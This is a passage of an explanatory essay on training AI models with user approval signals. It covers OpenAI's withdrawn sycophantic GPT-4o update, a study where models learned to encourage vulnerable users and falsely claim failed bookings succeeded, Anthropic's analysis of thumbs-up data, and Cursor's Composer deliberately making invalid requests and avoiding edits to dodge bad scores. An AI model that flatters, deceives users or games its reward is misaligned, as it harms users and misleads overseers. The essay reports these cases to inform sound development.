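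Many tweets had the same score, and breaking ties in favour of the less hostile ones greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. But that rule reflects the researchers' view of what is good for society as well as the users' wishes.

Nobody used the third feed, so the study can't show whether people would have stayed with it. Half of the tweets available for it were ones Twitter had picked for engagement. Users might welcome polite tweets from political opponents, but there may have been few to choose from.

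### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

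According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher:

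- With weights of 90% and 10%, the frank answer leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.
- With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

Training now favours flattery, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI blames the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

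OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update based on the users' response. The trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so it was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to win approval in the wrong way.

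In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people tire of or come to regret, but less with flattery they keep enjoying. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people whom a chatbot supported were more inclined to use it again.

### Training on simulated approval

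OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much harm came from the thumbs data. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied approval on its own by training small language models on feedback from simulated users. The main model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all cases. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful behaviour in four settings:

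- **Therapy:** It encouraged users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs.
- **Booking:** When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it claimed that the booking had succeeded.
- **Advice:** When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- **Politics:** It agreed with users' opinions, however extreme.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% did. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement, and the other 980 only of sound advice:

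| What the model does | Thumbs-ups |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 980 |
| Encourages everyone | 20 |
| Encourages the 20 and advises the rest | 1,000 |

A developer who checked average behaviour would probably miss this. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to fix the therapy model, though it improved test scores. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. With this filtering, the booking model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

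No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in the advice setting was unrealistic. The descriptions of vulnerable users also included hints that they were gullible, although the model still learned to target them in a version without such hints. The study is good evidence of what training can do when a few users reward harmful answers, but it doesn't show how many real users would reward them.

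### Approval in conversations that may do harm

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such users in Anthropic's data. They used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of risk. Claude might lead a user to believe something false, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

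To study approval, the researchers used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-ups |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a judgement or acted against their own values | Well below average |

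The last two rows differ in whether users had noticed a problem. Some people sent a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had come to believe in a conspiracy still believed in it, so they had no reason to complain. A developer who trained on these ratings would learn from the mistakes that users regretted but could reinforce the ones they never noticed.

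This correlation may have other explanations. People who seek validation from a chatbot may give more thumbs-ups than people who want help with a spreadsheet, although the pattern was similar across subjects. The classifiers also mainly measured the potential for harm, and some users may be content to let an AI decide what they write.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited risky answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. This hardly changed the share of risky answers. The reward model therefore neither favoured risky answers, as users apparently do, nor steered selection away from them.

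### Roads do not learn from drivers

Toll payments can mislead researchers too. Some drivers pay because they are late or overestimate the time they will save. But training a model on approval can itself lead users to misjudge its answers, because the model varies how it talks to them and training reinforces whatever they reward. The Californian toll roads did not adapt in a way that made drivers misjudge their journeys.

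A model can also earn a higher score by changing what the developer records. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid request to another program. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, and so avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

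Jackson and colleagues argue that tricks like these are more likely to be caught in a live product than in a simulation, because real users have work to finish and will complain. They treat each trick as a bug report. The argument works well for programming, where broken code tends to cause trouble eventually, but it is much weaker when a chatbot confirms a user's false belief, because that user is unlikely to report anything.

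Paid annotators are less exposed to this kind of influence than users are. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general. But users tell a chatbot about their work, their health and their arguments at home, and Williams and colleagues point out that a model can use this information to tailor its behaviour to each person's weaknesses.

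Influence also makes it harder to correct behavioural data. If drivers overstate their time savings by half, an economist can measure the error once and allow for it in later studies. When a measurement is used to train a model, the training itself may increase the error. Before Han and colleagues trained on hearts, their reward model had predicted the popularity of ten versions of Meta's assistant with a correlation of 0.95. But Meta had not directly trained any of those versions to win hearts. Once the researchers did, saying goodbye became an easy way to raise the score.

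Developers can watch for signs that training has gone too far. In the twelfth version of Meta's characters, the reward model scored the new answers higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. When Meta released this version, regular use barely changed and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats it as a warning sign if the reward model scores the new answers higher more than 65% of the time.

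### Missing users and missing answers

The people who give feedback are not typical users. The hearts on Meta's assistant are concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so training on them gives a model little information about what people want from, say, a tax calculation. Anthropic lists three kinds of user conversation in its training data, which are conversations submitted as feedback, conversations from users who have opted in, and conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy. Users who neither submit feedback nor opt in are therefore missing unless one of their conversations is flagged. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common in the rated data during 2025, but they couldn't tell whether users had changed or different users had started giving ratings.

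Heavy users also count for more, because someone who has 100 conversations a week contributes as much data as 100 people who have one each. Meta partly corrects for popularity by limiting any one character to 3% of the conversations it selects for training, and it ensures that at least 10% are first exchanges.

People who stop using a product drop out of its usage data, which can make the product look better. Meta's measure of how much people use its characters averages only over those who use them. Suppose five people chat for ten minutes a day and five for two minutes, an average of six. If the second group quits, the average rises to ten, although nobody is chatting more. Meta also measures how regularly people in the whole test group use the characters, and that figure would fall.

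Usage data also show only how people reacted to the answers they received. Companies can show different versions to randomly chosen users, as Meta and Cursor did, but this compares only the versions they have built. Ordinary ratings don't provide that comparison. If someone gives a thumbs-up to a conversation in which Claude agreed that their colleagues were plotting against them, the rating doesn't show whether they would have preferred an answer that questioned the idea.
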